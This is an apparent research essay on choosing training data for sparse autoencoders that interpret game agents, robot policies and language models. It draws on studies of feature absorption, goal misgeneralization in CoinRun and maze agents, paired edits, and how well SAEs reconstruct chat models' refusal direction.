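The scores are now mainly a historical baseline. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the two measures did not clearly distinguish its nested dictionaries from four other designs. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on the Othello model at similar sparsity and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. They did not vary the source of the SAE's data either.

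A researcher could run the missing experiment by passing championship games and random games through the same Othello model, training SAEs on the activations from each set, and scoring them on the same boards. This would take little compute, since each of Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs trained in less than a day on one graphics processor. The championship collections contain only about 8 million positions, so the random-game SAEs would have to train on the same number.

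### Valid states from a generator

A simulator can place the agent, objects and walls directly, and a level generator can produce whole new layouts. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses both approaches in small mazes. Moving only the agent gives new starting states that it could have reached in training, while changing the layout as well gives unreachable ones.

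If a level generator always produces two features together, generating more levels will not separate them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where nearly every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. SAE training data collected from the original mazes would rarely include a key that the agent had no use for, however many mazes the researcher generated.

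*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar task and classifies levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish them, because an agent that values keys for their own sake makes long detours. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent still ends up opening chests, so the goals are not distinguished. The counts are only a rough guide, since unreachable keys and chests do not affect the best route.

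Generated states can break a correlation using only familiar objects. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the colour of a key and door depends on the door's position during training, and both are grey in the test. The door has three possible positions. If each position has its own colour, the training mazes contain three combinations of colour and position, and choosing the two independently would give nine. An SAE could then separate colour from position. Activations for grey keys, by contrast, would also reflect the agent's response to a colour it had never seen.

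Generated states are most informative about an agent's ordinary behaviour when the agent could encounter similar states in use. Mazes with extra keys meet this condition if users might run the agent in them. Otherwise, they show how the agent would generalise, which may be worth knowing but is separate from how it ordinarily behaves.

### Changing one thing

Suppose a room has a locked door, and the agent always collects a key before going to the door. "Beside the door" then never occurs without "holding the key", a pattern that leads to feature absorption.

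A researcher could put the agent in a random cell and give it the key half the time. Of 10,000 such states, about 50 would have the agent beside the door without the key and another 50 would have it there with the key. The other 99% would not help measure this contrast. The two groups would differ by chance in everything else that varies, such as the time remaining. For each neuron, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of √(2/50), or 20%, of the neuron's usual standard deviation.

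A *paired edit* wastes far less. The researcher takes 5,000 recorded frames of the agent beside the door with the key, copies each one, and returns the key to the floor in the copy. This gives 100 times as many examples of the missing combination. In the simplified model from earlier, where each feature has its own direction, everything that the two frames share cancels:

x(original) − x(edited) = the sum of the features that changed

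The difference includes "holding the key", but also the key's presence on the floor and anything the network computes from that, such as a decision to turn back. Moving the key to several cells would help separate its location from the fact that the agent isn't holding it. If the network has a memory, the researcher must also replay an episode in which the agent never picked up the key, or the memory will not match the frame.

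An SAE trained on the pairs alone would store the feature for being beside the door in its bias, because the agent is beside the door in every frame. The researcher can avoid this by adding ordinary play to the training data or by keeping the pairs for testing.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used paired edits on an agent that had learned to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 area, and when it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes still went to the top right. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent chose its moves made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent much more likely to do so, so the vector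 does not work as a simple control for how much the agent seeks cheese.

The study did not use an SAE, but similar pairs could show which latents respond to the cheese and which to the corner. Moving the cheese would be a safer edit than removing it, because every training maze contained cheese. Likewise, returning the key to the floor is safer than deleting it, because the agent could walk to the door without collecting the key.

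Even a small edit to a game can disrupt an agent. In Amidar, the player earns points by covering line segments. Witty and colleagues built a version in which they could change one part of the game at a time. In one example, filling a single segment before the game began cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, although the agent had less left to do. After edits of this kind, or a change in the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still. These edits also produced last-layer activations far from those of the training states. A researcher should therefore measure how far the edited activations lie from ordinary ones, even when the edit is small.

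### Impossible inputs

Noise breaks nearly every correlation, but it usually removes the features too. Random pixels are unlikely to contain a ghost, for example.

Impossible boards, which no legal game could produce, can be more informative. Othello-GPT receives only moves, so Li and colleagues could not give it an impossible board directly. Instead, they altered its activations until a probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 such cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model apparently processes these boards much as it does real ones. Training an SAE on the altered activations would be partly circular, though, because the probe determined how they changed.

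A model's ordinary behaviour can include states that break the rules. When Cao and colleagues let Othello-GPT sample its own moves, about 11.5% of games contained an illegal one. They also replaced one move in legal games with either an illegal move or a different legal one. An illegal move typically changed the activations less than a legal move did. When they scored moves by the size of this change, a random illegal move ranked as more suspicious than a random legal one 68% of the time. This rose to about 75% when they measured the change in the latents of the best SAE. The illegal moves appeared only in the tests, so a dictionary can help analyse such states without being trained on them.

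The main risk of training on impossible inputs is that they take up latents. If noise replaces 10% of the data, the value of a latent for a feature of strength 1 in 1% of ordinary states falls from 0.0090 to 0.0081 at λ = 0.1. A latent for a direction of strength 3 in 1% of the noise then has a higher value, 0.0087. If the noise produces hundreds of such directions and the dictionary has no spare latents, training lowers the loss by using latents for these directions instead of for ordinary features. The researcher would have to measure whether noise activates a particular agent this strongly.

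A simple check is to count the live latents that activate only on generated states. If frames were independent, it would take about 300,000 frames of ordinary play to have a 95% chance of detecting a latent that is active once in 100,000. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real number is higher. The same count on an SAE trained without generated states provides a baseline, since some of its latents may also respond only to strange inputs. If the share of live latents is 5% for that SAE and 25% for the one trained with noise, the difference, about a fifth of the live latents, is probably due to the noise.

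Some latents that activate only on generated states represent rare situations the agent could still encounter, such as falling into the mud in the grid. Recording how each state was made lets the researcher separate these latents from those that respond only to noise.

The other check is whether editing a latent changes the agent's actions in reachable states. Removing a latent has no effect where it is already inactive, so the researcher first needs a reachable state that activates it. For the mud latent, the researcher can start the agent in the mud, remove the latent's contribution and see whether the agent still gets out. If no reachable state activates the latent, the researcher can add its direction to the agent's activations during ordinary play and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. A larger effect would show that later layers respond to the direction,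 but not that the agent uses it in practice.

Replacing activations can also change an agent's actions for reasons unrelated to what those activations track. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese's location, and replaced their values with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but also in 11% when it was in the same place.

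## What language models show about own and outside data

Researchers have done part of the comparison for language models that is missing for game and robot agents. They kept the model fixed, trained SAEs on different text, and compared the results.

When a language model writes, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for that token are its policy. Each passage it writes is therefore a rollout, and a collection of these passages is on-policy data. Web text run through the same model is more like a set of human demonstrations, because the model processes tokens that someone else chose.

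The analogy between language models and game-playing agents is weak in two ways. First, after each move, the game also changes in ways the agent did not choose, such as a ghost changing direction. When a language model adds a token, the next state is just the old text plus that token, unless a user or a software tool replies. Second, most language models learned by predicting web text, so human writing puts them in familiar states. An agent trained only by reward may never have encountered human play, and its closest equivalent to web text is a complete log of its own training.

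### Text sampled from the start token

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unreliable when they learn from text unlike the model's training data. They had each model generate text from only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. They then trained TopK SAEs on about 100 million tokens from each source (150 million for the largest model), with two random seeds per source, and measured the shared ratio between the seeds.

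The most unusual outside data were instruction datasets, which pair tasks with answers. The Pythia models tested had not been trained to follow instructions. For Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their latents, compared with 22% for each of two instruction datasets and 13% for a third. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% for the model's own text, 71% for each of the same two datasets and 61% for the third. The narrowest lead for the model's own text was about 10 latents out of 14,336.

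Cho and colleagues also trained SAEs for Pythia 2.8B on text written by Pythia 1.4B, and the ratio fell from 29% to 23%. Both models were trained on the same text, so the smaller model's writing should not have been far out of distribution for the larger one, yet SAEs trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the better instruction datasets. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, but each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so chance could explain some of the gap.

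Own text had no such advantage over two large collections that consist mostly or entirely of web text, the Pile and FineWeb:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The ratio was lower with the model's own text in nine of the ten comparisons. Sources never differed by more than about 4 percentage points, while the differences between models were more than ten times as large.

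Cho and colleagues suggest that web text has the advantage of variety without the disadvantage of being unfamiliar to these models. In the texts they sampled from Gemma 2 2B, only about 1,000 of the 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary appeared as the first token, although 93% appeared somewhere in the sample. To make the samples more varied, they propose choosing the first token evenly from the whole vocabulary or sampling at a higher temperature. For a game agent, the equivalents would be random starts and more randomness in choosing actions.

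All these ratios are values of W, because they compare SAEs trained on the same source. The study does not report B, the ratio between SAEs trained on different sources, so it shows how repeatable each dictionary is but not how much the dictionaries differ. The 26% to 59% overlap that Peng and colleagues found is between SAEs trained on different text distributions. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the same distributions. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%. The overlap between the SAEs is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities in the text.

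### Latents that respond to random tokens

Cho and colleagues call a latent a *fake feature* if it is active on more than 10% of the tokens in randomly generated sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on own text had a smaller share of fake features than SAEs trained on either web collection. For Llama 3.2 3B, about 35 of the 18,432 latents were fake when the SAE was trained on own text, compared with 54 for the Pile and 50 for FineWeb. GPT-2 is also one of the five, but its averages were close, at 14 for own text and 14.5 for the Pile.

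The two exceptions were the Pythia models. They had trained only on the Pile, which may explain why web text suited their SAEs equally well or better. In every case, fewer than 1% of latents met the definition.

The name "fake" may also be wrong for some of these latents. A latent could activate on random tokens because the network represents that a text makes no sense, or because the latent tracks something present in nearly all text. The definition does not depend on how often a latent is active on ordinary writing, and the study did not examine what individual latents meant.

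Own text had a clearer advantage in another test, in which the researchers trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions to judge whether a review was positive or a sentence grammatical. Across six models and three tasks, the SAE trained on own text gave the most accurate classifier in 12 of 18 cases. These included all six grammar cases, though the margins there ranged from only 0.01 to 2 percentage points. So although the SAEs trained on own text were less repeatable than those trained on web text, they often kept slightly more of the information these classifiers needed.

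### Stability and completeness

A dictionary can be stable because its data are narrow. In the grid, SAEs trained on greedy play with different seeds could all learn the same latents for the five visited cells, and none would have a latent for the mud.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a dictionary that is highly stable but incomplete. The team studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, because they wanted a short list of the kinds of step a model takes. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they trained an SAE with 15 latents from five different seeds. On average, 93.3% of the latents (14 of 15) matched between runs. Fifteen latents can describe the main types of sentence,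 but the network must represent far more.

A high shared ratio is evidence that a latent did not arise by chance. It gives no information about features missing from every run, which researchers can find only by looking for something known to be in the network.

### A direction that web text left out

A chat model is a language model trained further to hold conversations and, usually, to decline harmful requests. Its *refusal direction* is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. An SAE that represents the model well should be able to rebuild this vector from a few latents, so the vector can be used to test SAEs. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that SAEs trained on chat-focused data can approximate the refusal direction.

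That earlier experiment used a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They formatted the passages from the Pile as user messages so that formatting would not distinguish the two sources.

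The refusal direction was computed from the model's activations on 64 pairs of requests, then again from each SAE's reconstructions of those activations. The chat-trained SAE reproduced the direction much more accurately than the web-trained SAE. One of its latents approximated the direction about as well as 32 latents from the web-trained SAE.

Another SAE was trained only on the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens. It still reproduced the direction more accurately than the SAE trained on four times as much web text, so the benefit seems to have come from the requests themselves. The experiment did not test on-policy data, because the model wrote none of the text. Even the replies in the full collection came from other chatbots. The conversations were outside data, like the web text, but they contained the relevant situation more often.

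The researchers measured the direction before the model started its reply, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that arise while the model is writing. They thought the model's own replies might matter for those features but did not test this. They also used only one small model and trained only one SAE per dataset, so they could not estimate how much the result would vary between seeds.

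The likely explanation is that web text often mentions bombs and fraud but seldom contains someone asking an assistant for help with them. Going by the pattern Templeton and colleagues measured, a concept must occur roughly once in 33,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent in a dictionary of this size. Harmful requests may well fall below this rate in the Pile and above it in a collection of chatbot conversations.

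### Moving an SAE between models

SAEs trained on a *base model* (a language model before its chat training) often work well on the chat model made from it, which seems to conflict with the result above.

In tests on Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, researchers replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the Pile. The chat model predicted text about as well with the base model's SAE as with its own. The researchers had to exclude unusually large activations, which made up under 1% of the total and occurred mostly at start tokens and line breaks. The base SAE did not transfer to the chat version of the original Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually far during chat training. On replies written by Mistral's chat model, the base and chat SAEs again did about equally well, but both reconstructed these replies less accurately than web text.

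Galichin and colleagues measured how much SAEs degrade after transfer in six pairs of base and chat models, at three depths in each. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of web text, then changed the data and the model one at a time. Switching from web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%. Across models and layers, they reported a total degradation of 5% to 10%.

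More of the loss came from the data than from the model. The refusal experiment had a similar result. An SAE trained on the *base* version of Qwen with chat data reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with web text. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the models' original training data.

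A more recent result, from *SharedSAE* (2026), is even more favourable to reuse. The paper describes a single dictionary shared by four base models of about 1 billion parameters each. When the researchers kept this dictionary frozen and adapted a Llama chat model to it, the result scored 1.006 times as well as an SAE trained for that model alone. They caution that one chat model is not enough to show that this holds in general.

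### Why a good average can hide a gap

The SAEs that Galichin and colleagues trained reconstructed chat activations, on average, only slightly less well than web activations. But for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the best combination of 64 selected latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so about three-quarters of the direction's squared length was missing (1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74).

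Galichin and colleagues interpret this as *feature drift*, in which chat training makes existing features activate in new situations, and the base model's SAE already has latents for some of these features. Only 5 of the 64 latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests were the same in the base and chat models, which fits that view. The similarity may also be low because the web text contained too few examples of harmful requests for the SAE to learn the missing part. Training an SAE of the same design on chat data and scoring it on the same direction would help separate the two explanations. The way Galichin and colleagues selected latents may also have lowered the similarity, since other latents in the dictionary might have captured some of what was missing.

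Average reconstruction could not have revealed the problem. Suppose a feature occurs in one token out of 50,000 and accounts for a quarter of the variance in the tokens where it does. An SAE that misses it entirely loses about

0.25 / 50,000 = 0.000005

of the total variance, or 0.0005 percentage points. Even if the feature were a hundred times more common in chat data, missing it there would cost only 0.05 points. In the Qwen experiment, the web-trained SAE explained 75.4% of the variance on chat text and the chat-trained SAE explained 81.2%. A gap of nearly 6 points must come mostly from differences that affect many tokens. The missing refusal latent would have been invisible in it.

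The same applies to the change in a model's predictions when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, because that measure is also averaged over ordinary text.

Collecting more data from the same source does not solve this. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, 2026) kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many distinct activations they included. With about 32,000 latents, an SAE trained 32 times on each of 40 million distinct activations explained nearly as much variance as one trained once on each of 1.28 billion. Dictionaries with four times as many latents needed about four times as many distinct activations.

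Reusing activations gives the SAE more chances to fit the features in the sample but cannot add missing ones. If a feature occurs in each activation independently with probability p, a sample of U activations lacks it with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. The rarest features that a dictionary of this size would probably cover occur about once in 32,000 tokens, so 40 million tokens contain each of them about 1,250 times. The sample is therefore already large enough for most features the dictionary can hold, and learning a feature that the source rarely or never produces requires data from another source.

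Koriagin and colleagues tested each SAE on text of the same kind as its training data, so their plateau does not show how well an SAE would handle other kinds of data. At the same dictionary size, reaching the plateau took about 80 million activations for mathematics and 40 million for Python code. Game frames would probably require even more, because neighbouring frames are so similar. Reconstruction was again an incomplete measure of SAE quality, since feature absorption tended to increase with more distinct activations in two of the three dictionary sizes they checked.

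### Reasoning and agent transcripts

Developers of publicly released SAEs have chosen different kinds of training data. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use on-policy text for chat models. They take users' prompts from two public collections, have each Gemma 3 chat model write its own replies, and continue training the base model's SAEs on the results. Starting from the base model's SAEs relies on the finding that SAEs transfer well, and it makes the base and chat dictionaries easy to compare. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, uses only text sampled from the models' original training data.

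Neither release shows which choice is better. Unless they state otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluate their SAEs on the original kind of training text, which would miss most of what the replies added. Measuring the value of a model's own replies would require training two SAEs on the same prompts, one with that model's replies and the other with replies from a different chatbot.

SAEs for studying reasoning have also been trained on both kinds of text. Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs on reasoning that each model had written itself. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) instead trains SAEs for a Qwen model and a Llama model on 114,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. In the terms used for agents, these examples are expert demonstrations. They may include reasoning steps that the smaller models would seldom produce and leave out those models' typical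 mistakes.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing two ways of acting with the same network. They trained one SAE on 108 million tokens from a reasoning model that worked through mathematics problems before answering, and another on 65 million tokens from the same model answering directly. Each SAE had 65,536 latents. The 20 most active latents had a lower average activation with the working than without it (about 9.0 against 11.7) but a higher maximum (about 75 against 60). Cheng and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning depends on a few intensely active features, and direct answers on a broader set.

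The two SAEs also differed in their training settings. One used batches of 1,024 activations for four passes through the data, and the other used batches of 128 for three. Since each mode had its own dictionary, some of the contrast may come from how the SAEs trained rather than how the model works. With a single SAE trained on both modes together, researchers could compare the modes using the same latents.

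Training on a model's own reasoning also preserves its verbal habits. If a model often writes "wait" before it checks a step, a latent that responds to the word will look like a latent for checking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by inserting a few words or word fragments associated with a latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the latents that had seemed specific to reasoning. For the remaining latents, the researchers used a language model to help find non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. Similarly, if an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, it is hard to tell whether a latent responds to the situation or to the action.

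Transcripts of language models that use tools or play games are the closest match to the agents discussed so far, because the environment responds to the model. In their Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues applied a ready-made SAE to such transcripts and excluded instructions, game updates and tool responses from their counts. Excluding the game updates when training an SAE would be a different choice, because the agent's network processes those updates as well as its own messages, and the training data would lack the moments when the network first takes in a new situation.

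## Testing whether the agent's own data hid something

In the refusal experiments, researchers found a gap in a dictionary because they already had a direction to look for. The same approach works for a game agent if the researcher picks a feature and checks whether the dictionary has a latent for it. A dictionary trained on the agent's own play can lack that latent for four reasons, each with its own test.

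| What happened to the feature | Example from the game CoinRun | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The network never learned it | Whether a coin is visible | Supervised probe on varied states |
| The network represents it only in states the agent doesn't visit | A coin behind the player | Reconstruction error by type of state |
| It always occurs alongside another feature | A coin and the end of the level | Paired edits that separate the two |
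| It is always present | The player's character in the middle of the screen | Mean activation |

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The player starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the player dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

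In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

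They then let the player pass through the end wall. The player kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The coin, the end wall and the far right of the level had always been in the same place during training, and different parts of the network had learned to rely on different ones.

Recording more ordinary levels would not help an SAE tell the coin from the end of the level. The agent's behaviour doesn't settle whether the network represents the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent reached coins that had been moved somewhat more often than it would have hit invisible ones by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin only 3.6 percentage points more often than a program making random rightward moves, and suggests that the agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference.

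### Whether the network learned the feature

A researcher looking for the coin with a supervised probe would record activations on many levels, label each frame by whether a coin is visible, and train the probe on some levels and test it on others. The coin's position has to vary in both the training and test levels, because on ordinary levels the probe could score perfectly by detecting the end wall.

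The researcher should also run the probe on an untrained copy of the network. Even random weights pass on some information about the image, so the result suggests that the trained network learned something about coins only if the probe does clearly better on it than on the untrained copy. If the probe fails at one layer, the feature may still be present at another, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

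*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes networks that seem to have lacked relevant features. Filan trained them to predict the reward in CoinRun, then examined them with probes and hand-edited frames. The networks had low error on ordinary test data, but they did not adequately represent the relevant features and badly mispredicted rewards in unfamiliar situations. Better SAE data could not have recovered features that the networks lacked.

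Other networks can represent an object in places where it never appeared in training. In the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, some channels tracked the cheese even outside the corner where it always lay in training. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, in one of these channels, often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. But the cheese had moved around within its corner during training, so this is only partial evidence that an agent trained on CoinRun would represent the coin in new places.

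A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the agent uses it. Grant and colleagues trained probes on five robot policies to identify the type of instruction each had received, such as a normal, empty or negated one. The probes were over 99% accurate. Yet when the researchers told one of the policies, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

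### Varied training levels

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the *diversity hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a network tends to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction when its training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. They studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that varies the layout of objects, and found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detected objects.

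To test this, they trained two agents for each number of levels, ranging from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent. On average, the researchers rated about 20% of the features as interpretable with 100 levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. Success on new levels rose from about 63% to 99% over the same range.

The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

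Later work showed that having many levels is not enough if they all share the same coincidence. Langosco and colleagues used procedurally generated levels, but the coin was always at the end, and their agent learned to run there. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the goal could appear across quite a large area.

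All of these experiments changed the agent's training and therefore its network, but moving the coin while collecting SAE data does not. The new data can help an SAE separate features that the network already represents separately, but it cannot teach the agent what a coin is worth.

### Features in unvisited states

Suppose the probe shows that the network represents a coin behind the player. In ordinary play the coin is never behind the player, because it is at the right end of the level and taking it ends the level. A researcher could place coins near the start, let the agent run past them, and compare the SAE's reconstruction error on those frames with its error on frames from ordinary play.

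Total error could miss the loss of a single feature, as with the refusal direction, so it is better to measure the error along the feature's own direction. Take pairs of frames with and without the coin, and call their activations x₁ and x₀. If u is a unit vector along the average difference between them, the share of the feature that survives reconstruction is

ρ = u · (x̂₁ − x̂₀) / u · (x₁ − x₀)

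If the activations differ by 3 along u and the reconstructions differ by 0.3, ρ is 0.1 and the SAE has lost 90% of the feature. A ρ near 1 means the reconstruction keeps the feature, though it may combine several latents to do so.

A low ρ doesn't prove that the training data lacked the feature, because SAEs also lose information about states they have seen. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SAEs trained on rollouts of the robot policy OpenVLA. On one set of tasks, a simple classifier could tell successful rollouts from failed ones with 97.6% accuracy using the original activations, but only 79.4% using the SAE latents, averaged over successes and failures.

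The researcher therefore needs a comparison, such as a second SAE trained with the same settings and number of frames, but with some frames that show coins behind the player. If ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.8 with each of several seeds, the original data were the problem. If it stays near 0.1, likely causes include a dictionary that is too small, a sparsity limit that is too strict, and too few examples of the feature.

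### Features that always occur together

To test whether one latent represents both the coin and the end of the level, the researcher can make four versions of a frame: with the coin and the end wall, with only the coin, with only the wall, and with neither. Some of Filan's edited CoinRun frames lack the coin, and in others the platform continues past the coin instead of ending at a wall.

Let x₁₁, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₀₀ be the activations for the four versions, in that order. If the network represents the coin and the wall in separate directions that simply add together, then

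x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀ = 0

If the network responds only to the combination, showing either object alone produces the same activation as showing neither, and the left-hand side equals x₁₁ − x₀₀. In that case the network never learned the coin as a separate feature, and no change to the SAE's data will produce a latent for it. Real networks may fall between these extremes, so the researcher should compare the length of the left-hand side with that of x₁₁ − x₀₀.

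If the network separates the objects, the same four frames show whether the SAE does too. With separate latents, removing the coin turns off one latent and leaves the other unchanged. A joint latent weakens when either object is removed. In the simplified model with λ = 0.1 and features of strength 1, its activity falls from 1.36 to 0.66, and ρ is exactly 0.5 for each object. With absorption, removing the coin can turn off one latent and turn on another that was inactive before, even though the wall is present in both frames.

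Adding a few edited frames to the training data would probably not separate a joint latent, because in the simplified model, merging the two features gives a lower loss until each occurs alone about 6% as often as they occur together.

Whether two objects coincide also depends on what the SAE takes as a single input. The earlier layers of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, have a separate vector for each area of the screen. The coin and the wall are in different places, so an SAE that takes one area's vector at a time might separate them even on ordinary levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes SAEs of this kind for a box-pushing puzzle. Each input is the 32 numbers for one square of a 10 × 10 grid, so each latent's activations across the squares form a map of the board.

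Hilton and colleagues also found separate directions for coins and walls in data from their agent's own play. They used a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into a small number of non-negative parts, to each area of the screen separately. The problem with ordinary CoinRun data is therefore most serious in later layers, where a single vector describes the whole screen.

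Splitting the screen into areas has limits because each area's vector can contain information from its neighbours. Some of the Sokoban latents were one square away from the object they tracked. Hilton and colleagues found that their agent once mistook a yellow-brown background shape beside a wall for a coin, which raised its estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. The wall may have contributed.

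Some features also coincide within one object. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The original line's colour and shape are in the same place on the screen, so separating them requires frames that show lines of other colours or yellow objects of other shapes.

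### An object and its usual place

Grant and colleagues make a broader version of this argument for robots. They write that an object and its location during training "co-vary in every learned feature". If so, we cannot tell by editing one feature whether the robot is moving towards an object or towards the place where that object was during training.

They used *activation injection* instead. They recorded a policy's activations as it performed one task, then used them to replace its activations, step by step, while it attempted another task in a different scene. In π0.5, they did this in the last two layers of the action expert, the part of the network that generates movements. With near ties excluded, the robot's actions were closer to those of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. It completed the task it was attempting only 2.6% of the time. Random directions of the same size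 produced actions closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about chance. The effect was weaker in two other policies, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

In a test with a physical robot arm, the team moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the injected activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without them, it went to the new position.

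These results are good evidence that the last layers of π0.5's action expert specify a movement to a particular place, but weaker evidence that the network cannot separate the object from its place. The injected activations came from a run in which the object was at the old position, so even a network that tracked the object perfectly would have sent the arm to the old position. Without injection, the arm followed the moved object, which suggests that the network used the object's current position.

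The argument is more convincing as a warning about training data. In simulated tasks where objects rarely move, an SAE gets few examples that could separate the object from its location. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time when the objects were moved slightly. When they cut the robot's fine-tuning data to a tenth, injection was just as effective, so the amount of data seems to matter little here. They predict that more *varied* data would weaken the effect.

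A direct test would move one object at a time, without injection, and record which latents respond. A latent for the object should stay active wherever the object is moved, while a latent for the place should also respond to other objects put there. If every latent activates only when an object is in its usual place, the claim holds for that dictionary. The four-way comparison above would then show whether the network or the SAE was responsible.

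### Features that are always present

In the version of CoinRun that Hilton and colleagues used, the player's character is always in the middle of the screen. If the network represents this fact, an SAE trained on ordinary play will store it in the bias, as with "outside the mud" in the grid.

To check, the researcher first finds a direction u for the feature, using a probe or edited frames such as Filan's, some of which have no player character. The researcher then measures the component of each ordinary activation along u. If these components average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the feature is almost constant, and the bias should also have a component of about 3 along u.

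Many researchers subtract the average activation before training. The feature is then in that average, and the SAE never receives it. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* describes an SAE with a learned bias, trained on activations already centred on the mean of 500 rollouts. Anyone checking such an SAE has to add the subtracted average back to the bias.

Both a constant feature and one that occurs only in unvisited states can give a ρ near zero, but they cause opposite reconstruction errors. If the training data never included a coin behind the player, the SAE's reconstruction lacks the coin's direction when the coin is there. The reconstruction adds the direction for the player's character when the character is missing, if every training example included it.

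Without a particular feature in mind, the researcher can compare the average activation on ordinary play with the average on varied states. In the simplified model, the difference is

Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) aᵢ dᵢ

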